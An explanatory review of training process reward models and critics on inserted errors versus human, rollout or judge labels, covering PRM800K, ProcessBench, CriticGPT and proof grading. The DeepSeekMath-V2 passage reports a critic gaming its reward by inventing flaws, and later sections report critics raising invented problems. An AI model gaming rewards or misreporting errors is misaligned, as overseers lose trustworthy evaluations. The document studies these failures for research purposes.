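# Training critics and process reward models on synthetic errors or on human labels

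## What are process reward models and critics, and where do their labels come from?

Process reward models and critics are language models trained to find mistakes in the step-by-step work that language models produce on mathematics problems, proofs and programming tasks. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution for correctness. A critic writes a critique that points out errors in an answer. Both need many training examples with the errors already marked, and these are hard to get. People can mark the bad steps, but this is slow and takes skill. Developers can also insert errors into good answers, infer a step's quality from how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer, or ask a second model to judge the work.

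### One wrong solution, three evaluators

Maya buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each, pays with a 20-dollar note, and shares the change equally between two children. How much does each child get? Suppose a model answers:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The change is 20 − 12 = 6 dollars.
3. Each child gets 6 ÷ 2 = 3 dollars.

The correct change is 8 dollars, so each child should get 4. Step 2 is wrong. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but it uses the wrong number from step 2.

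The simplest evaluator is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to the whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) samples 100 solutions to each training problem and labels each one correct or incorrect based only on whether its final answer matches the known one. In our example, the model's answer is 3 and the correct answer is 4, so the label is 0, and a good ORM would score the solution near zero. That score doesn't show where the solution went wrong. The label can also be wrong. If the model had made another mistake in step 3 and written 6 ÷ 2 = 4, the two errors would cancel and the solution would be labeled correct.

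A PRM would return three numbers, say 0.98, 0.05 and 0.10, and the drop at the second locates the error. Conventions differ on how to treat the third step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the PRM no labels beyond the first wrong step. To get a single score for the whole solution, *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies the step scores, which gives about 0.005 here, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest one, 0.05.

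A critic would write a sentence or two saying that step 2 is wrong because 20 − 12 is 8, so each child gets 4 dollars. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) presents CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques like this for computer code. CriticGPT takes in a question and an answer, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on them.

A critique gives a reader more information than a number does, but it can combine a correct verdict with an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then grade the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. When the training reward depended on the grade, the critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof while describing flaws that were not there. The team therefore had experts rate the critiques too, and trained a second model on those ratings to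 check the flaws the critic reported.

PRMs and critics overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes "generative" PRMs, which write out a check of each step before they score it. A general-purpose language model can also serve as a critic, given only a suitable prompt.

### What training rewards

The usual training objective for a PRM is binary cross-entropy, summed over the steps of a solution:

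$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of labelled steps, $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and $r_i$ is the PRM's score for that step, between 0 and 1. In words: on a correct step the penalty grows as the score falls toward 0, on a wrong step it grows as the score rises toward 1, and training adjusts the model to make the total small. (The formula in the *Math-Shepherd* paper lacks the minus sign, evidently a slip.)

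In the pen problem, using natural logarithms, a score of 0.98 on step 1 adds 0.02 to the loss, and a score of 0.05 on step 2 adds 0.05. If the PRM had given step 2 a score of 0.90, that step would have added 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. An ORM uses the same formula with one term, for the whole solution.

The origin of the labels matters because the loss compares a PRM's scores only with those labels. If a labelling method tends to mark a certain kind of bad step as correct, a PRM that fits its data perfectly will do so too. More data from the same source does not fix this.

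Critics are trained differently because they learn from text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to imitate critiques written by people (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). For CriticGPT, people rated several critiques of the same answer, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

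### What people use these evaluators for

In the simplest use, a model samples many solutions to one problem, the evaluator scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one.

Developers also use the scores as rewards to train the model that solves the problems. An ORM can reward only the finished solution, while a PRM can reward each step. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, the small open model Mistral-7B solved 77.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, before this training. It reached 81.8% with rewards from an ORM and 84.1% with rewards from a PRM. The DeepSeekMath-V2 proof writer learned from its critic's grades and, with extensive sampling and checking, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. An evaluator's blind spots are more dangerous in training than in choosing among answers, because the model can learn to exploit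 them.

Critics also help human reviewers. Saunders and colleagues report that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. This kind of help has since become routine in programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

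The standard for a good evaluator depends on its use. Trębacz and colleagues reason that a comment to a programmer is worth making only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm (a reported error that doesn't exist). So they accepted a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. For a checker that only supplies rewards during training, they recommend the opposite, tolerating more false alarms to catch more bugs.

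### Who makes the error, and who makes the label

A training example for an evaluator pairs a piece of work that may contain an error with a label, and the two can come from different sources. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps written by a model, and released about 800,000 of these step labels as PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* also used model-written steps, but labeled them using rollouts. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a large language model judge each step.

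To create inserted errors, the developer instead starts with an acceptable answer and adds a mistake. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code and describe each one. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a program that corrupts one step in a chain of logical deductions and recomputes the later steps so that they follow from the corrupted one. For most error types, the program also uses a symbolic prover to confirm that the corrupted step does not follow from the earlier ones. Because the program inserts the error, the developer knows which step is the first wrong one.

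| Source of data | Who produces the error | Who produces the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The model that wrote the solution | A person who reads the steps | PRM800K, from Lightman and colleagues |
| Inserted errors | A person, a program or a model that edits an acceptable answer | The same editor, who knows where the error is; for critics, people may also rate the critiques | Human editors in McAleese and colleagues, a program in Chi and Wang |
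| Rollout labels | The model that wrote the solution | A completer, together with a check against the known answer | *Math-Shepherd*, from Wang and colleagues |
| Judge labels | The model that wrote the solution | A second language model that reads the steps | The judge-labelled set of Zhang and colleagues |

Human, rollout and judge labels normally describe natural errors, which a model made by itself while attempting the task. Only inserted errors are themselves artificial.

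The word "synthetic" can describe either the errors or the labels. Zhang and colleagues use "data synthesis" to mean generating rollout labels for ordinary model solutions. Lightman and colleagues use "synthetic supervision" for experiments in which labels from a large PRM replaced human labels in training smaller PRMs, again on natural errors. CriticGPT's training data mostly combined artificial bugs with human ratings. A claim that synthetic data matches human data can therefore concern the errors, the labels or both, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. A project can also change the source of one while keeping the source of the other. The DeepSeekMath-V2 team began with expert grades on model-written proofs and replaced the experts entirely with an automatic procedure in the last two rounds of training, but the errors in the proofs were natural throughout.

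### How to test an evaluator

Two tests recur in this literature. One directly measures whether the evaluator can find the mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with problems from four public sets: GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and two sets of mainly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and one model then re-divided them into steps of comparable size. The team sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

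Experts with doctoral-level training then looked for the first wrong step, if there was one. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to a total of five, until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded any solution on which no three agreed, and over the whole process it discarded about 30% of solutions. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably removes some of the hardest cases. Of the 3,400 remaining solutions, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 do not.

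On a flawed solution the evaluator scores a hit only if it names the exact first wrong step. On a correct one it must raise no false alarm. Call the two accuracies $a$ and $b$. The headline score is their harmonic mean, which the benchmark calls F1 (elsewhere that name usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

One PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the first error in 48.0% of the flawed MATH solutions and passed 90.1% of the correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two numbers, is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 ÷ (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6. The ordinary average would be 69, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower number. This keeps an evaluator from scoring well by passing every solution, which would give it an average of 50 but an F1 of 0.

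The other test, best-of-N, measures how well the evaluator picks answers. For each problem, a fixed model samples N solutions and the evaluator scores each one. If the evaluator is a PRM, the tester combines its step scores into one number by taking their product or minimum. The tester then keeps the highest-scoring solution, compares its final answer with the known one, and reports the share of problems answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues used N = 8, and *Math-Shepherd* used N = 256. The usual baseline is a majority vote among the same N answers, which needs no evaluator.

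Best-of-N evaluation checks only final answers, and this limitation matters more as problems get harder. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with a correct final answer, experts found an error in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. Comparing final answers misses all of these errors, which are the ones a PRM or critic is most useful for catching. PRMs and critics are therefore best judged by their accuracy on flawed solutions that models actually wrote, together with their false alarm rate.

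Tests on inserted errors are easier to build because nobody has to find the mistakes. But a planted error may differ from a natural one in kind or severity, or carry traces of the editing, and an evaluator could learn to detect those traces instead of checking the work. McAleese and colleagues tested for such traces by training models to distinguish tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than the natural ones people had already caught, and harder for people to spot.

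*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) has 83,456 step labels, far more than *ProcessBench*, but its errors were injected into correct solutions by a language model. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 unedited solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and human labellers spent more than 500 hours on the 1,860 steps. On the same F1 measure, the strongest open PRM they tested scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

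Both figures are for natural errors, so tests on natural errors don't all set the same standard. The drop has several possible causes: the problems are harder, most ask for an open-ended argument where *ProcessBench* mostly has short answers, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the graders rejected steps without enough justification. The weaker evaluators failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct.

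## How do people label reasoning steps, and how reliable are they?

Before labelling starts, the people running the project have to decide what counts as a wrong step and how much of the answer labellers may see. The decisions behind PRM800K are the most important to examine because its labels are public and other teams have trained on them.

### How PRM800K was made

Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, so under these definitions even a correct step is negative if it is too hard to check. The neutral label let the team decide later how to treat ambiguous steps, and the choice made little difference. Their best PRM picked a right answer on 78.2% of test problems when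 neutral steps counted as positive, and on 77.4% when they counted as negative.

Labellers saw the problem and its correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team worried that a worked solution would bias them toward one method. The team included the answer because it sometimes helped labellers clear up their own misunderstandings.

A sample record that OpenAI published with the data illustrates the procedure. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step of the model's solution restates the goal and the second proposes factoring both numbers. The labeller rated both neutral. In the third step, the model incorrectly writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller rated it negative. The labeller then rated four alternatives to that step, one of which repeated the mistake, and stopped, so the later steps of the solution have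 no labels.

In phase 1 of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several candidate steps at each point, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If every candidate was bad, they could write their own. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress, and labellers spent much of their time supervising them. For phase 2, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and had labellers stop at the first step they rated negative. Stopping there also made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and process labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one.

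The team also chose which solutions to show labellers. A PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious blunder, so in phase 2 they looked for convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that end in a wrong answer but get a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Phase 2 had ten rounds, and between rounds the team retrained the PRM on everything labelled so far. Choosing examples by what the current model gets wrong is a form of active learning. The scores were high only in relative terms, though, and the factoring solution above reached a labeller in one of the late rounds even though the PRM had given it a score of only 0.01.

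Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions to qualify for phase 2. Each later round contained 10 to 20 hidden check questions, and the team dropped labellers whose work got worse. The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems remain after excluding quality-control items and tasks that labellers could not finish.

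### What the labels achieved in 2023

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on these labels and used the resulting PRM to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM clearly beat both an ORM and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The ORM did only slightly better than the majority vote. The score is of historical interest now, but the experiment persuaded many people that step labels were worth paying for.

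The PRM also did better on new material. On 234 questions from recent exams, it chose a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote. The exams included physics and chemistry, although the labellers had marked only mathematics. On the 60 chemistry questions, the PRM got 80.0% right and the ORM 68.9%.

This comparison of step labels and outcome labels was unfair. The ORM had about ten times as much training data, drawn at random, while active learning had skewed the PRM's data toward wrong answers. Repeating the collection under controlled conditions would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They had it label solutions written by a small model, then trained small PRMs and ORMs on identical solutions with those labels. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute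 than the large ones. Because the large PRM tended to approve steps, the team counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative.

Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. The team also trained one set of ORMs on whether the final answer matched and another on whether the large PRM rated every step acceptable. The second set did noticeably better. Some of the value of process labels therefore comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a single label for the whole solution can provide that benefit too.

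The measured benefit of active learning comes from the same setup. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the team built training sets from 80% convincing wrong answers and 20% the most convincing of the remaining solutions. By comparing the slopes of fitted lines, they estimated that each label was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Applying this figure to PRM800K, as is often done, is questionable because a model rather than people supplied the labels in this experiment, and the selecting PRM stayed fixed, whereas the PRM800K project retrained it between rounds. When the team tried retraining in the small experiment, it was unstable and brought no gain.

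The large PRM that stands in for human labelers also misses some errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counted five ways to swap a ball of the same colour, but didn't account for Bob holding two balls of that colour after Alice's move. The large PRM accepted this step, and small models trained on its labels would learn to accept such steps too. The experiment didn't train any small PRM directly on the human labels, so it doesn't measure how much is lost when a model replaces people.

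An earlier project had found much less benefit from step labels. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems. Choosing among 96 solutions, their PRM left 14.1% of final answers wrong and their ORM 14.8%. The ORM's step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels (85%) better than the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). They suspect that checking steps is easier to learn than working out the answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two projects to scale, because in their own results, training on a small number of step labels also works about as well as training on a large number of outcome labels. The harder problems in MATH may also contribute to the difference.

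### How often labellers agree

Uesato and colleagues also measured how often labellers agreed. Their labellers saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that must be undone before the solution can succeed. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entry test, which required three right verdicts out of four. The team later removed four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, along with a fifth of the training data. In the remaining data, two labellers picked the same first mistake 92% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the team had used the same problems to decide which labellers to remove.

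Those were mostly solutions to problems the model tended to get wrong, where the mistake is often plain. The picture changes for solutions with a correct final answer. Two labellers asked whether the reasoning was sound throughout agreed 87% of the time, which sounds nearly as good. But most such solutions are sound, so two people who rarely object will agree often whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

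$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The labellers' kappa was 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. On the earlier task, kappa was 0.915.

The paper's headline result depends on how the two labellers' judgments are combined. On average across the labellers, the best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its solutions with correct answers. The figure is 6.8% if an error counts when either labeller saw one, and zero if both must have seen it. Uesato and colleagues also looked at five flagged solutions picked at random from another of their models and thought one was fine; the labeller had objected to a blank line.

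The main published indication of PRM800K's label quality is the 75% pass mark on the screening test for labelers. This mark is an entry requirement, not an estimate of label accuracy, and someone could qualify while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of the questions.

Labelling mistakes harm some evaluators more than others. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of PRM800K's step labels were randomly flipped before training. PRMs that output only a score were highly sensitive to the flips when judging GSM8K solutions. Generative PRMs, which write out their checks first, still performed well in mathematics. Real labelling mistakes, though, probably cluster on steps that are hard to judge instead of occurring at random, and an evaluator can learn a consistent mistake more easily than noise.

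Harder problems make all of this worse, as the ProcessBench annotations show. Zheng and colleagues at first gave their experts no reference solutions. Even people with doctoral-level training hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and the work became slower and less accurate. The team then supplied reference solutions, which the PRM800K labelers did not get. The table gives annotator agreement on the solutions kept in the benchmark.

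| Problem set | Correct solutions: first three experts agreed | Flawed solutions: first three experts agreed | Flawed solutions: needed five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 26.6% |

Part of the gap between the first two columns arises because three people must name the same step out of five to nine to agree on a flawed solution, while there is only one way to call a solution correct. The drop from the top row to the bottom is harder to attribute to how agreement is counted. These numbers also exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, nearly all for lack of agreement. With those included, the first three experts were unanimous on a little under half of all solutions.

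In under 1% of cases, the experts found no mistake in a solution whose final answer was wrong. Most of these solutions were to olympiad-level problems. Agreement among experts is evidence that a label is right, but several experts can miss the same mistake.

### What PRM800K does not cover

All of PRM800K's problems come from MATH. To get enough of them, Lightman and colleagues included 4,500 from the official test set, so only the other 500 test problems are safe for evaluating a PRM trained on this data. ProcessBench also draws on the MATH test set, so such a PRM may have already seen some ProcessBench problems, though with different solutions.

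The solutions all came from one model, a version of GPT-4 that the team had trained to put each step on its own line, while ProcessBench has solutions from twelve models.

PRM800K's selection rule favoured convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 13.2% of the phase 2 solutions end correctly. The dataset must therefore contain few solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Uesato's labellers agreed least on such solutions, which make up about half of the correct-answer solutions to the hardest problems in ProcessBench. Despite the shortage of these examples in its training data, the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K beat every other open PRM in their ProcessBench comparison.

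### Human-graded proofs

Since 2025, much of the new human labelling has moved from steps to whole proofs, where there may be no final answer to check. The largest public set is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their national selection, graded 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. They wrote a short justification for each grade, and could comment on particular sentences or decline proofs they did not feel able to judge.

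Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$ and $p$ is about 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and when an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other is more likely to miss it too. The judges' mistakes are therefore not fully independent, and the true error rate is probably higher than 5%.

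The labels were still good enough to train on. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. Its accuracy on 292 held-out proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, and to 88.1% with a majority vote over five attempts. That equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same voting and came close to GPT-5, at 90.8%. A grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs, which helped. On proofs from elsewhere, the trained model did less well but still beat the original. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect grader would score only about 95%.

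Shao and colleagues extended this approach in DeepSeekMath-V2. They gathered 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had experts score a sample of model-written attempts. The critic's reward was one minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so a close score earned partial credit. After they added experts' ratings of critiques to the training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. A model trained on those same ratings produced the quality figures, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh expert review. The better evidence is that a proof writer trained against the critic solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and human experts checked the proofs.

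Finer grades are harder to agree on. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 flawed solutions to 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems on the usual 0 to 7 scale. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar 87.5% within one point, for the 41% of its 435 model-written proofs that more than one expert graded. Those experts had practised together first and used a marking scheme for each problem.

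With so few proofs, Ma and colleagues used the grades to choose an evaluator instead of training one. They tried several models and prompts and compared the scores with the experts'. Much of the improvement came from adding a reference solution and the marking scheme to the problem and proof, which cut the average error of OpenAI's o3 model from 1.68 points to 0.96. Averaging several runs reduced the error to 0.93. When the finished evaluator chose among 16 proofs of each problem, its picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for picks based on the human grades and 2.48 for picks by a simple correct-or-incorrect evaluator.

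## Do critics trained on bugs inserted by people find natural bugs?

People who label steps or grade proofs have to find the mistakes first, and they miss some. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by paying people to insert bugs into code, so whoever inserted a bug knew what a good critique of that code should mention. CriticGPT, the critic they trained this way, also did well on natural bugs, though most of the evidence concerns bugs that people had already noticed.

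### An earlier critic that learned from written critiques

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had trained a critic two years earlier mainly on natural errors. Labellers critiqued model-written summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and the critic learned to imitate these critiques from 15,277 training examples. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

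Labellers found fault with 78% of model-written summaries when they saw the critic's suggestions and 54% when they didn't. To check whether labellers were simply accepting bad suggestions, the team used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded it. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without (each ±5 points). The writers judged 71% of assisted labellers' critiques valid, and 73% of unassisted labellers', so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

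So a critic trained mainly on natural errors helped people find planted ones, but labellers found its critiques helpful much less often than human ones. A critic trained by imitation is also unlikely to write anything its labellers would not have written. Reinforcement learning can go beyond what labellers would write, but it needs a reliable reward, and labellers comparing critiques agreed only about 75% of the time.

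### How contractors planted the bugs

McAleese and colleagues started with ChatGPT's answers to real requests for code, mostly in Python. Contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, they ran an existing critic on the edited code and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team twice replaced this critic with a newer one, so contractors tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early version of CriticGPT.

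The one-in-three rule can admit bugs that the critic usually catches. If a critic catches a bug with probability $c$ on each independent attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability $1 - c^3$. A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time would therefore pass the check about 49% of the time. The team did not strictly enforce the rule, but reports that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find.

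The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, though they sometimes rated a model's as more helpful.

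CriticGPT is based on GPT-4 and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on the overall ratings. Most of the rated critiques were of code with planted bugs, and fewer were of unmodified answers with no known bug.

The finished system also searches for a good critique each time it runs. The search forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the best two, and repeats this for four rounds. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

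$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours longer critiques. In the paper, "CriticGPT" normally means the trained critic with this search, and "RL only" means the critic without it.

### Why a known bug helps

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on ratings collected on ordinary model answers instead. Many of these answers have no severe bug, so there is little to learn from them. When an answer does have one, raters may not notice that every critique has missed it. They may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may reward good style.

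Contractors agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When two contractors compared critiques of ordinary low-rated answers, they often disagreed about which was better overall. They agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and they could see a description of it. The paper shows these results only as plots.

The description is probably what helps the raters here, and natural bugs can have descriptions too. In the tests on natural bugs, contractors saw a description written by the person who first found the problem. Nobody in this project trained a critic only on natural bugs with good descriptions, which would have separated the benefit of knowing the bug from the benefit of inserting it.

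The closest experiment trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics trained with inserted bugs. The drop on natural bugs suggests that training with inserted bugs teaches critics more than how to recognise inserted bugs.

This is the study's most direct evidence that planting bugs helps, but it is weak. GPT-4 did the scoring instead of human raters, the result holds for one compute budget, and the paper gives no figures. The experiment also removed the planted bugs and their descriptions together, so their effects can't be separated. The team suspects that disagreement among raters made the reward model worse, which fits the agreement data, but they did not test this separately.

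### Results on natural bugs

The main test of transfer used answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline that a contractor had already rated poorly while pointing out a clear problem. The paper calls these human-detected bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 62.8% of the time, counting ties as half, and the margin of error excludes an even split. They preferred them to critiques from ChatGPT, given only a prompt, 62.7% of the time. Both figures are preference rates, not the share of bugs CriticGPT found. The paper's abstract reports 63% as the preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports it as the preference over ChatGPT's.

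Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs. Poor transfer may not fully explain the drop, because the human critiques were also stronger on natural bugs, where they were more often comprehensive. On the harder inserted bugs, the reviewers, who took a median of about fifty minutes per answer, wrote short reviews and sometimes did not know the libraries involved.

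A cleaner comparison used a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long as CriticGPT and with a similar setup, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On the human-detected bugs, CriticGPT was more comprehensive than this model and raised fewer false alarms, even without the search. Training on mostly inserted bugs therefore improved the critic's performance on natural ones.

Natural bugs carry no traces of editing, so the gains on them suggest that the critic had not merely learned to spot tampering. The team also looked at the 10% of cases where its largest tampering detector was most confidently wrong, and critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them.

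Relative to ChatGPT, however, the critic without search did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT. They attribute this partly to ChatGPT's larger training budget and partly to the critic's caution, since it made fewer claims and got a larger share of them right. Search recovered much of the lost coverage by making the critic comment on more passages. The 63% result comes from the critic with search, so it understates this weakness.

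### False alarms

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 was asked to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so the function would also accept a file in a directory called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT caught this security hole, a natural bug, but also made unnecessary complaints, such as that the function opened files only for reading, which the request did not rule out. At least one of its comments on an encryption function written by a person described a bug that did not exist.

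In the study, model critics invented problems and raised nitpicks far more often than human reviewers did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. Critics that invented more problems also caught more real bugs, because a longer list of reported problems is more likely to include a real one.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and only occasionally added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but had fewer false alarms, and other contractors preferred them to critiques by unassisted people 60.4% of the time. However, according to OpenAI's summary, trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about a bug that a model invented.

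### Bugs that people had missed

The human-detected set is a poor sample of natural bugs because it contains only bugs that the first reviewer noticed. A critic is most useful on the bugs that reviewers overlook. The inserted bugs were artificial, so neither set shows how often CriticGPT catches natural bugs that people miss.

Two smaller experiments come closer to answering this question. In the first, the team ran the critic, without the search, on a large sample of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of supposedly flawless answers that low.

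The critic clearly found some errors that the first rater had missed, in tasks quite unlike most of its training. But the fourfold difference does not measure how much a critique helps a reviewer. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which may already have been worse, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general. Some reviewers may also have believed false critiques. Having people review the flagged answers without the critiques would have separated these effects.

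The second experiment used competition programming problems, where a test suite shows whether a solution works. The team sampled many solutions to hard problems and paired one that passed with one that failed, so the errors were natural. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The critics could not find the natural errors reliably enough to be useful.

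This was an early critic without the search, and the problems were deliberately hard, so the result does not show that training on inserted bugs caused the failure. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic failed because each critique came from a single attempt, while finding a correct solution took many samples. A critic trained on natural bugs might have failed too, but they did not train one for comparison.

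The study covered only short pieces of code, averaging under 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and did not examine bugs spread over many lines or several files. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for deployment. Their reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. It found a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in model-written code, but this test also included only problems that people had already identified.

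### Later comparisons of inserted and natural bugs

Later work compares the two kinds of bug more directly, but mostly with reviewers that weren't specially trained as critics, or with models that repair code instead of criticising it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 general-purpose models on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug from a code-writing model, and a version in which a program had changed one operation. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both tests, 22% and 21%.

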